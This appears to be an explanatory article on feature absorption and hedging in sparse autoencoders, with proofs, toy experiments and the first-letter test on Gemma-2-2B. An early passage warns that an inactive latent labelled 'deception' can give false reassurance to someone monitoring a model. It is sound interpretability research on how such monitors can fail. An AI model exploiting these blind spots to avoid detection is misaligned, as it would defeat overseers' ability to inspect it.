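# Feature absorption and feature hedging in sparse autoencoders

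## What a sparse autoencoder is meant to recover

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It reconstructs the activity at each point as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one property that the larger network represents, such as a text being in French or a word beginning with S. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internals of trained networks to work out how they compute their outputs. Two systematic errors limit what researchers can learn from the list. In feature absorption, the SAE leaves out the direction for a general property on some inputs that have the property, because a more specific direction represents it instead. In feature hedging, the direction for one property also includes part of a correlated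 property that has no direction of its own.

The problem shows up in ordinary use. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines an SAE that Google DeepMind trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. One of its units, number 6510, fires on tokens that begin with S (a token is a word or word fragment that the model reads as one piece). Anyone looking through its examples would readily label it "starts with S", but it does not fire on the token "short". The language model still has the information, since it can spell the word, and a simple classifier trained on the same layer's activity gets the first letter right.

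A token may begin with S even when unit 6510 is inactive. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cautions more generally that an inactive unit does not mean the information is absent. This hardly matters for spelling, but it would matter a good deal to someone who monitors a unit labelled "deception" and takes its inactivity as reassurance.

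### Features as directions

Each layer of a language model turns a token into a long list of numbers, its activation. One can treat the list as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Under the linear-feature assumption, which the literature calls the linear representation hypothesis, the model represents a property by a fixed direction in that space, and the activation contains more of that direction the more strongly the property is present. An activation $a$ is then a sum

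$$a = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its value on this input. Nearly all the values are zero on any one input, since a sentence about tax law has little to do with frogs. "Feature" here always means a property of the studied network, together with its direction. The SAE's own units are latents. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, keep the two words apart because the match between latents and features is exactly what one is trying to establish.

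Features are easy to read back when their directions are all at right angles to each other, but this is possible only if the model has no more features than dimensions. It may well have far more. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on synthetic data and found that when features are sparse, a network can store more of them than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then overlap, causing some interference between them.

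In the smallest case, two features share one dimension: feature A pushes a single number up, and feature B pushes it down. As long as A and B rarely occur together, one can read A from the positive part and B from the negative part, and the error shrinks as both get rarer. Discarding the part with the wrong sign is an example of the nonlinear filtering that *Toy Models of Superposition* describes. This filtering is necessary because, as Shi and colleagues point out, every purely linear readout in the one-dimensional case leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

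Undoing such a mixture is an old problem. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) traces it to Olshausen and Field, who explained the responses of cells in the visual cortex as sparse codes over natural images. Sparsity makes the unmixing feasible because there are many ways to write a vector as a sum of overlapping directions, but few that use only a handful of them. Compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that with suitable directions, one can recover $k$ active features out of $d$ exactly from on the order of $k \log(d/k)$ measurements. For 50 active features out of 100,000, that is about 380 measurements, up to a constant factor.

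However, that result assumes the directions are already known. In a language model they are unknown, so an SAE has to estimate the directions and the values together from activations alone.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

It does so with two linear maps and one nonlinear step. The encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, and the decoder adds up the directions of the latents that fired:

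$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$, and the latent fires when the activation has a large enough component in that direction. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat a$. The $b$ terms are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent's encoder and decoder directions need not match, and they differ under absorption.

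Training adjusts both maps to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal L = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity among the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Some SAEs add an auxiliary term to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive. The loss has no term for matching the network's features, so an SAE can recover them only as a by-product of reconstructing activations from few active latents.

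Several methods keep the number of active latents low. The original method uses an L1 penalty, in which $S(z)$ is the sum of the latents' activations. This penalty also shrinks activations that should be large, and it can be lowered without making fewer latents active. Halving a latent's activation and doubling the length of its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves that latent's penalty. To prevent this, every decoder direction is commonly fixed at length one. TopK uses no penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest latent activations on each input, setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can have more active latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which the latent outputs zero, and penalizes the number of active latents directly.

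TopK and BatchTopK SAEs drop the term $S(z)$ from the loss. They enforce sparsity through the budget of active latents instead, so the loss formula alone does not show whether an SAE is under pressure to use few latents.

Width is the number of latents an SAE has, and L0 is the average number active on one input. The SAE with the "starts with S" latent has a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 59, so fewer than 0.4% of its latents are active on a typical token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs for their benchmark, *SAEBench*. They recommend comparing methods at several L0 values between 20 and 200, the range in which earlier work had found the most interpretable latents.

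Neither an SAE's width nor its L0 measures how many features the network has. Whoever trains the SAE chooses the width, and in one SAE with 34 million latents, trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million latents were live. Good reconstruction at a low L0 is also weak evidence that the SAE has recovered those features. An infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and offer no insight (Karvonen et al.), because it would be a lookup table with one entry per activation.

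### Comparing a latent with a reference

We can only tell that a latent misses "short" if we have an independent estimate of where "starts with S" lies in the activations. The usual reference is a probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled activations, in this case labelled with each token's first letter. A probe defines a direction, which we can compare with a latent's encoder or decoder direction by cosine similarity. This is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing opposite ways. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 26 letters and picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to each probe. For every letter, one latent, or at most a couple, clearly had a higher similarity than the rest.

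A probe is only a reference, because it shows that a linear readout can find a property in the activations, not that the network uses that property. Shi and colleagues note that broad families of properties are linearly readable even in randomly initialized networks.

Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tokens begin with S, and a latent fires on 85 tokens, 80 of which begin with S. Its precision is 94% and its recall is 80%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.86. Latent 6510 has an F1 score of 0.81. Inspecting only the examples on which a latent fires most strongly gives some evidence about its precision but none about its recall. Precision and recall also trade off against each other. Among the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested, first-letter latents tended to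 have high precision and low recall when L0 was low, and low precision and high recall when L0 was high.

How much we can infer from an inactive latent depends on which tokens it misses. In the invented example, the latent is inactive on 915 tokens, 20 of which begin with S, so its inactivity lowers the chance that a token begins with S from 10% to about 2%. That would be decent evidence if the misses were random. Under absorption, the general latent tends to miss particular words that have their own latents, and for those words its inactivity is almost no evidence about the first letter.

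Which words or features are at risk of absorption or hedging depends on which features occur together. Two features are correlated when the presence of one changes the chance of the other. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives an example in which feature 2 occurs on 20% of the inputs that have feature 1 and on 10% of those that lack it. If the percentages were swapped, the two features would be anti-correlated. If the 10% were zero, feature 2 would never occur without feature 1, which would make feature 1 the parent and feature 2 the child. "Short" is a child of "starts with S", as "pig" is a child of "mammal". Absorption requires a parent and a child, whereas a correlation is enough for hedging if the SAE has too few latents.

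### Splitting without loss

*C²R* (2026), a paper on an altered training objective, describes the ideal as a one-to-one match between latents and features. Real SAEs often depart from this ideal through feature splitting, which does little damage. In feature splitting, a wider SAE may have several specific latents where a narrow one has a single general latent. For example, in an SAE on layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Someone who wants "starts with L" can combine the two, and for some purposes the separate latents are more useful.

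In the absorption paper, Chanin and colleagues detect such splits by training a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They take a rise in F1 of more than 0.03 as a sign that the added latent carries part of the feature. Adding the second latent raised the score sharply for L but hardly changed it for N.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses sets to distinguish clean splitting from absorption. When a general latent splits cleanly, the specific latents that replace it together cover its inputs, with almost no overlap. In absorption, the parent's latent doesn't fire on some of the child's inputs, and the latent that does fire there appears to represent something else. Hedging is a different fault, in which the latent's direction is itself a blend of features.

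A harmless split into finer latents may reflect finer features in the network, but it may also occur only because it lowers the loss. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, so the true number of features was two. For every sparsity penalty weight up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents.

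### The assumption and the estimate

The linear-feature assumption holds that a network's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and training an SAE is a procedure for estimating those directions. When an SAE misdescribes a network, either the assumption or the procedure may be at fault, and the two are easy to confuse. Training can run without trouble even if the assumption is false, though the assumption may still be a useful idealization. Engels and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues discuss, report that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle within a two-dimensional plane. If so, no single direction represents the day. The interpretation of those circles is disputed, but an SAE trained on such activations would return a reconstruction either way.

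The estimate can also be wrong even if the claim is true. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that linear features and superposition do not together guarantee a unique dictionary, because correlated or hierarchical features can support substantially different decompositions of the same activations. We cannot directly check which decomposition is right in a language model because, as Karvonen and colleagues note, there are no ground-truth labels for its internal features.

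Synthetic data avoid this problem. Chanin and colleagues built 50-dimensional activations from four orthogonal features. The first fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features fired independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly, with each latent's encoder and decoder directions matching a different feature. Chanin and colleagues then made the second feature fire only when the first was present, still on 5% of inputs. Every activation was still an exact sum of a few fixed directions, and the SAE still had as many latents as there were features, but the latent for the first feature no longer fired when the second was present.

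## Why a sparsity constraint silences general latents

The two runs of that four-feature experiment differed only in which features occurred together, so the hierarchy must have caused the gap in the first latent's firing. Chanin and colleagues also compared the SAE's learned directions with the true ones. The parent's latent still had the right decoder direction, but its encoder responded to the parent only when the child was absent. The child's latent had the right encoder direction, but its decoder blended child and parent. Each of the two independent features had its own latent, with the correct encoder and decoder directions.

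On inputs with both features, the child's latent supplied both directions by itself, so reconstruction did not get worse and the L1 penalty applied to one active latent instead of two.

### A proof for two features

In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues turn this observation into a proof. Call the parent feature $f_1$ and the child $f_2$. They are unit vectors at right angles, and each has strength 1 whenever it is present. An input contains both with probability $p_{11}$, the parent alone with probability $p_{10}$, or neither. The child never occurs alone, so $p_{01} = 0$. The proof leaves out the constant offsets and compares a family of SAEs that differ in one number, $\delta$, between 0 and 1:

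$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1.$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the encoder directions of the two latents, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their decoder directions. At $\delta = 0$ each latent matches one feature, and at $\delta = 1$ absorption is complete.

If the input is the parent alone, the first latent fires at 1, the second stays at 0, and the output is $f_1$, as it should be. If the input is $f_1 + f_2$, the activations are

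$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2)\big) = 1 - \delta, \qquad z_2 = 1,$$

and the output is

$$\hat a = (1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

The parent's latent contributes $\delta$ less of the parent direction, and the child's latent contributes $\delta$ more, so reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The reconstruction error therefore does not favor the faithful dictionary over the absorbed one during training.

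The L1 penalty does distinguish them. The activations sum to $2 - \delta$ when both features are present and to 1 when the parent is alone, so the average cost is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}.$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, provided the child ever occurs, and is lowest at $\delta = 1$. In the experiment, the parent occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. Before weighting by $\lambda$, the penalty drops from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Multiplying both values by $\lambda$ doesn't change their order, so in this setting any positive $\lambda$, however small, favors full absorption over the faithful dictionary.

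*sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*, a post that sketches the same proof, uses animals as an example. An active "elephant" latent already implies "animal", so activating a separate "animal" latent would make the representation less sparse without adding information.

### Decoders of length one

At $\delta = 1$ the child's decoder direction has length $\sqrt 2$, but SAE training usually fixes every decoder direction at length one. If the absorbed dictionary's advantage depends entirely on this extra length, the proof would not apply to ordinary SAEs.

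It still wins under that restriction. Shortening $d_2$ to length one means that the child's latent must fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1 to give the same output. The cost becomes

$$p_{11}\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10},$$

which at $\delta = 1$ is $0.05 \times 1.414 + 0.20$, or about 0.271. That is still below 0.30, and more than half of the original saving remains. The cost also still falls all the way from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$, because $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ grows more slowly than $\delta$.

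Because each decoder vector has length one, the triangle inequality implies that the activations must sum to at least the length of the input to reconstruct it exactly. The input $f_1 + f_2$ has length $\sqrt 2$, and the absorbed dictionary's activations on it sum to exactly $\sqrt 2$. So for inputs made up only of this pair, no choice of weights gives an exact reconstruction with a lower L1 penalty than full absorption.

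JumpReLU penalizes the number of active latents, so decoder length has no effect, and the penalties at the two ends of the family are again 0.30 and 0.25. Every small increase in $\delta$ lowers the L1 penalty, but JumpReLU's penalty falls only when the parent's latent switches off completely, because a latent that fires at 0.1 counts as much as one that fires at 1.

### Why the encoder and decoder come apart

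Under absorption, the parent latent's encoder and decoder directions must differ. The child latent's decoder now includes $\delta f_1$, some of the parent direction, so if the parent latent still fired at full strength alongside it, the output would contain $(1 + \delta) f_1$ instead of $f_1$. To prevent this, the parent latent's encoder has to subtract the child direction. Its decoder can stay $f_1$, because under full absorption the latent fires only when the parent feature occurs without the child.

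The encoder of the child's latent must detect the child and ignore the parent, or the latent would fire on every input with the parent. Its decoder can safely include the parent, because the parent is always present when the child is.

*Tree SAE* (2026) derives a similar pattern by solving for the encoders at which the gradient of the reconstruction error is zero. For a small coupling $k$ between the two latents, the parent encoder is about $d_1 - \tfrac{k}{2} d_2$ and the child encoder is about $d_2 - k d_1$. If $k$ is the overlap between the two decoder directions, as the form of the gradients suggests, then substituting the decoders from the proof gives a child encoder of exactly $f_2$. This suggests that the sparsity term of the loss favours blending the child's decoder, and that the reconstruction term then requires encoders that differ from the decoders.

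Because of this asymmetry, a latent's decoder direction can look perfect to someone inspecting the dictionary even when the latent fails to fire on some inputs that contain its feature. In the proof, the parent's decoder has a cosine similarity of 1 with the true parent feature at every $\delta$, but its encoder's similarity falls to about 0.71 at $\delta = 1$. Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between encoder and decoder might help detect absorption, though they caution that the mismatch may have other causes. The asymmetry also suggests forcing the two directions to be equal, as some altered training methods do.

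### Partial absorption

Real features probably vary in strength, and many related features don't form a strict hierarchy, in which the child occurs only with the parent. Chanin and colleagues relaxed the assumptions of constant strength and strict hierarchy one at a time. In one variant, the parent's strength varied around 1. In the other, all strengths were 1, but the child occurred without the parent in 5% of its appearances. The activations below come from the trained SAEs.

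| Variant | Parent feature | Child feature | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child sometimes alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

In the first variant, the parent's latent fires at 0.22 when the parent is at full strength. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. The latent still fires, but far too weakly, and it stops firing once the parent's strength drops low enough.

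The numbers are consistent if we assume that the child's decoder has length one and the child is reconstructed at strength 1. An activation of 1.27 then leaves $\sqrt{1.27^2 - 1} \approx 0.78$ for the parent direction, and adding the 0.22 from the parent's latent gives the true value of 1.00. On the next row, 0.78 plus 0.12 gives 0.90, which is also correct. On the last row of that variant, the child's latent alone supplies about 0.77, slightly more than the true value of 0.75.

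That overshoot explains why absorption stays below 1. The child's latent adds a nearly fixed amount of the parent direction, however strong the parent actually is. When this amount is too small, the parent's latent can add the rest, but when it is too large, the parent's latent cannot subtract the excess because activations cannot be negative. A larger fixed amount lowers the sparsity penalty on most inputs but causes errors where the parent is weak. The best amount is therefore towards the lower end of the parent's usual range.

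The second variant involves a similar compromise, and the family of SAEs in the proof makes it easy to calculate, again with decoders of unrestricted length. When the child occurs alone, the parent's latent stays off and the output is $f_2 + \delta f_1$. The unwanted $\delta f_1$ adds a squared error of $\delta^2$. Keeping only the terms of the loss that depend on $\delta$ leaves

$$p_{01}\,\delta^2 - \lambda\, p_{11}\,\delta,$$

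which is smallest at

$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\, p_{01}},$$

or at 1 if this exceeds 1. Suppose the child occurs on 5% of inputs, 95% of the time with the parent. Then $p_{11} = 0.0475$ and $p_{01} = 0.0025$, and a penalty weight of 0.05 gives $\delta = 0.475$. The parent's latent would fire at a little over half strength whenever the child was present. Full absorption would need a penalty weight of about 0.105.

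The ratio $p_{11}/p_{01}$ is how many times the child occurs with the parent for each time it occurs alone, which is 19 here. For two independent features with the original frequencies, the ratio is one third, and the same penalty weight gives a $\delta$ below 0.01, consistent with the near-perfect recovery of independent features. For a strict child, $p_{01}$ is zero and any penalty causes full absorption. "Short" is a strict child of "starts with S" because of its spelling, whatever the training text.

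The formula shows what makes absorption stronger or weaker, but it predicts individual runs poorly. In the second variant, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of about a third. Chanin and colleagues list an L1 coefficient of 0.00003 for their toy setup, for which the formula gives a $\delta$ of about 0.0003. Either their training code scales the two loss terms differently, or the trained SAE lies well outside the family. The child's latent does visibly depart from the family in one way, since it fires at 1.05 with the parent and 0.95 without, whereas in the family it would fire equally in both cases.

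### Absorption under a fixed budget

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, so the proof does not apply to them directly. They still learn absorption because they limit the number of active latents, and a latent used for one feature is unavailable for another. For example, suppose an input contains a parent feature, its child and one unrelated feature, but only two latents can be active. A faithful dictionary can represent only two of the three features, which leaves a squared error of 1. An absorbed dictionary represents the parent and child with one latent and the unrelated feature with the other, which reduces the error to zero.

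Chanin and colleagues tested this with a BatchTopK SAE on 12 orthogonal features. The parent occurred on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15% of inputs. The budget was an average of two active latents per input. One caption in the paper gives 12, but that budget would not constrain an SAE with 12 latents. After training, the latents for the parent and child showed clear absorption.

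An average input contains $10 \times 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14$ active features. A faithful dictionary would exceed the budget by 0.14 latents per input, so it would have to omit some features. Each omission adds a squared error of 1, making the average error about 0.14. Absorption uses one fewer latent on the 24% of inputs that contain the child, which lowers the average to 1.90. This is within the budget, so the dictionary can reconstruct every input exactly.

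If three latents could be active at once, a faithful dictionary would also satisfy the constraint, and absorption would not lower the loss. SAEs for language models have no such spare capacity. Those that Chanin and colleagues trained on two small models left between 11% and 26% of the variance unexplained, so a latent freed by absorption always has something left to reconstruct.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves a more general result about TopK that doesn't require the features to form a hierarchy. If some inputs contain more active features than the budget allows, the faithful dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected squared error, so some small change to its weights will always reduce that error. The improvement comes from mixing features in one latent. If two features both have strength 1 and only one latent is available, a latent that points along one of them leaves an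 error of 1, while a latent that points halfway between them leaves none.

When two features sometimes occur separately, a latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the input less accurately whenever only one is present. A strict child feature never occurs without its parent, so pointing its latent halfway towards the parent doesn't reduce accuracy in this way. This makes absorption an especially easy way to satisfy a tight sparsity constraint.

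### Features at other angles

The proof assumes orthogonal features, but the features in a network with superposition cannot all be orthogonal. It also covers only one family of weights, and Chanin and colleagues limit their conclusion to SAEs that learn weights of that form or have them imposed.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) removes the first restriction and much of the second. He studies an L1-penalized dictionary with unit-length decoders at any angle to each other and an idealized encoder that always finds the best activations. He derives conditions that every optimum must satisfy. One of them rules out any latent that fires only when another does, unless the two have the same decoder direction.

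A small adjustment to the two latents lowers the sparsity penalty without changing the output. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between the parent's and child's decoder directions, let $z_2$ be the child's activation, and suppose the child's latent fires only when the parent's does. Adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the parent direction to the child's decoder and lowering the parent's activation by $\varepsilon z_2$ leaves the output the same. The parent's penalty falls by $\varepsilon z_2$, while the child's rises by about $\varepsilon c z_2$ because its activation must increase when its decoder is rescaled to length one. The net change is $-\varepsilon(1-c)z_2$, which is a reduction at every angle except zero, so superposition may change the size of the reduction but cannot remove it.

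After full absorption, the two latents never fire together, so the condition no longer rules the pair out. The "dog" and "labrador" latents have become "dog, but not a labrador" and "labrador". Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of feature splitting in which one of the new categories covers whatever the specific latents do not.

Dorrell also checked the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Among about 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or 14 million pairs, he found no violations on the text that the SAE had been trained on. On French, German and code datasets he found violations, which tended to be hierarchical. The result fits the theory, but the test is lenient. When two decoder directions are at right angles, the pair passes if the child's latent fires above its overall average on just one token where the parent's is off. Dorrell also notes that his conditions are necessary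 but not sufficient, and that he derived them without using the encoder of any specific SAE.

### An optimum or a trap

Neither proof analyzes how training proceeds. Within the family that Chanin and colleagues study, the L1 penalty falls linearly from the faithful dictionary to the absorbed one, so no barrier separates them. But the slope is $\lambda p_{11}$, which is tiny for a rare child feature, and the proof doesn't show how long training would take to act on it. The evidence that training can reach absorption comes from the toy experiments.

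*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, that absorption persists because training gets stuck. The paper proves that a reconstruction loss with no sparsity penalty has many spurious partial minima, which are points that training cannot improve by adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder, even though better solutions exist elsewhere. It also shows that whenever an SAE can have one latent for a whole group of concepts, such as dog breeds, it can also have one latent for border collies and another for the remaining breeds.

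Better optimization should reduce absorption if training merely gets stuck in it, but make it more complete if absorption is the optimum. The second explanation fits the toy experiments better, because the absorbed dictionary reconstructs its inputs as well as the faithful one and has a lower total loss, whereas the partial minima in the theorem have a positive reconstruction loss. Tang and colleagues also treat a parent such as "dog" as the group of its breeds, with no direction of its own, so the theorem does not address the case in which a child's latent takes over the direction of a parent that is present at the same time. When they reinitialized inactive latents in an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, its loss fell, but a lower loss need not mean less absorption.

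Their analysis also approximates features as occurring one at a time. The theorem requires each of $n$ features to be active on at most a fraction $1/n$ of inputs, so on average at most one feature is active per input. At that limit, the bound on the approximation error equals the largest possible squared error on any input, so the approximation is informative only for rarer features. Their own synthetic benchmark has 1,000 features, each active on up to 1% of inputs, which is ten times the limit.

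One part of the theory by Tang and colleagues does agree with the proof by Chanin and colleagues. Tang and colleagues show that many different dictionaries can reach zero reconstruction loss, including some that recover none of the true features. The SAEs with different values of $\delta$ are a simple example. They all reconstruct perfectly, and the sparsity penalty selects the one with full absorption.

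### A threshold for a different event

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive an exact threshold for what they also call absorption, but the event is nearly the reverse. In their model, every child is a shared parent direction plus a residual of size $\alpha$ that is unique to it, and $k$ children are active at once. A dictionary with a latent for each child reconstructs the input exactly, at a penalty of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with a single latent for the shared direction pays only $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper when

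$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With two active children and $\alpha^2 = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.2. Above it, the general latent remains and the specific ones disappear. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, by contrast, the specific latent keeps firing and the general one stops.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their structural threshold differs from the firing pattern that Chanin and colleagues measure. When they compared the losses of the two dictionaries on synthetic inputs, the crossover was within 15% of the formula in all 30 settings, and TopK SAEs trained on such data matched the formula to within one unit of the budget in 12 of 16. The formula predicts the event they define well, but it does not give a safe level of sparsity for a latent such as "starts with S", because the proof by Chanin and colleagues has no such threshold for a strict child.

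## Testing a trained dictionary for absorption

The proof and the toy experiments predict that a general latent will miss inputs that contain a strict child feature. To check this in a language model, we need a property we can label correctly on every input. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a token. The spelling determines the label, and every word is a strict child of its first letter. The language model can also name the letter when prompted, so we can check which latents its answer depends on.

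### The first-letter test

Each prompt contains a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and "mirth has the first letter: M", and ends with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". A model that can do the task continues with "D". Chanin and colleagues used tokens made up of English letters, with or without a leading space. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, which identifies first letters well even in long tokens.

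The test examines the activation at the token "dog" in the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer of the model adds its output. Chanin and colleagues trained the 26 letter probes on 80% of the tokens and kept the other 20% for evaluation.

The next step is to find each letter's main latents. A letter that has split cleanly may have several. Chanin and colleagues find them with k-sparse probing, the same procedure they use to detect such splits. To choose the $k$ latents, they train an L1-penalized classifier on all the latents and keep the $k$ with the largest weights. Each added latent that raises F1 by more than 0.03 counts as another main latent.

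They then look for tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is inactive. The probe's success shows that the letter is still linearly readable from the activation, so the miss comes from the SAE.

The last step is ablation, which sets one latent to zero and measures how the model's answer changes. Chanin and colleagues run the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation, and they add the reconstruction error back so that the output stays the same until they remove a latent. They score the answer by

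$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l,$$

where $g_y$ is the logit of the correct letter and the sum runs over the 25 wrong ones. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token, before it converts the scores to probabilities. If $m$ falls by 1, the correct letter's probability falls by a factor of about 2.7 relative to the geometric mean of the wrong letters' probabilities. One could also compare the correct letter with the likeliest wrong one. In layers 0 to 3, this gave nearly the same pattern of absorption, at slightly higher rates.

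### The word "short"

In a prompt with a series of tokens that begin with S, latent 6510 in layer 3 fires on all of them except "short". Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead. It also fires on variants such as "SHORT", so an observer would probably label it as a latent for that word and see no connection with spelling.

However, its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. This is about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but it is too large to plausibly be a coincidence. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Even the highest of 16,000 random similarities would usually be below 0.1.

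Latent 1085 is only weakly aligned with the probe direction, but it makes up for this by firing about five times as strongly as latent 6510. The comparison is presumably with latent 6510's activation on other S tokens, since it is inactive on "short". A latent whose decoder has length one contributes its activation times its cosine similarity with the probe direction. For example, if latent 6510 normally fires at 10 with a similarity of 0.6, it contributes 6, and latent 1085 would contribute the same amount by firing at 50 with a similarity of 0.12. The reconstruction of "short" therefore contains about as much of the probe direction as the reconstruction of any other S token.

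Ablating latent 1085 changes $m$ by more than 6, or a factor of about 400 in the relative probability of the correct letter. Ablating any other latent changes $m$ by much less than 0.5.

Ablating latent 1085 also removes everything else it contributes about the word "short", so this result alone doesn't show that the S direction is responsible. Chanin and colleagues therefore subtracted the probe direction from the latent's decoder direction and repeated the ablation, which no longer had a significant effect. The subtracted part is only 1.4% of the decoder direction's squared length ($0.12^2$), but it accounts for nearly all of the latent's influence on the spelling.

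The result also helps answer the objection that a probe may find a direction the network doesn't use. Suppose the later layers read the first letter linearly from a different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the probe. If the rest of the "short" latent is unrelated to either direction, subtracting the probe direction would leave $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%, of the effect. The measured effect fell from above 6 to an insignificant level, so a mismatch of that size is unlikely. This is strong evidence about one word in one SAE, but it doesn't validate the probes for every letter and layer.

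Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer through the main latents. They set the latent for the true letter to zero and raised the latent for a random other letter to its average activation on tokens with that letter. In layers 7 to 9, the best SAEs allowed a substantial shift towards the new letter on average, but the edit worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because zeroing the main latent doesn't remove letter information that another latent supplies, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

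### From one word to a rate

To measure absorption across a whole SAE, Chanin and colleagues define

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of tokens the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

A token counts as an absorption if all the main latents miss it and one other latent clearly takes their place. That latent's ablation effect must exceed every other latent's by at least 1.0, and its cosine similarity with the probe must be above 0.025. When a letter has more than 200 missed tokens, the number of absorptions is estimated from a random sample of 200. Ablating latents one at a time is slow, so the effects are approximated with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient of $m$ along a path from a baseline to the actual activations.

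Suppose the probe gets 950 tokens right for some letter, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those misses meet the other conditions. The absorption rate is then 60/950, or about 6%, although the main latents miss about 16% of the tokens. The remaining 90 misses may include absorption that the test cannot detect, as well as ordinary failures to recognize the letter.

Chanin and colleagues chose the three thresholds by inspecting the data, and report that a range of values would work about as well.

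| Threshold | Purpose | Range that works similarly |
|---|---|---|
| F1 rise of 0.03 | Identify main latents beyond the first | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Cosine similarity of 0.025 | Exclude latents without the letter's direction | Above 0, below 0.05 |
| Lead of 1.0 in ablation effect | Require one dominant latent | 0.5 to 3.0 |

The cosine threshold is a weak filter, since about one in nine random directions in 2,304 dimensions would pass it. It mainly avoids running compute-intensive ablations on latents clearly unrelated to the letter. Most absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found had similarities between 0.05 and 0.15. The required lead in ablation effect does the most to distinguish absorption from coincidence.

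The F1 threshold determines where clean splitting ends and absorption begins. In a typical clean split, the second latent raises F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. If a letter's main latents never fire wrongly and catch 70% of its tokens, their F1 score is 0.82. Another equally precise latent would have to catch a further 4.4% of the letter's tokens to raise the score by the required 0.03. A latent for "short" and its variants catches far fewer, so it stays outside the main group even though every token it fires on begins with S.

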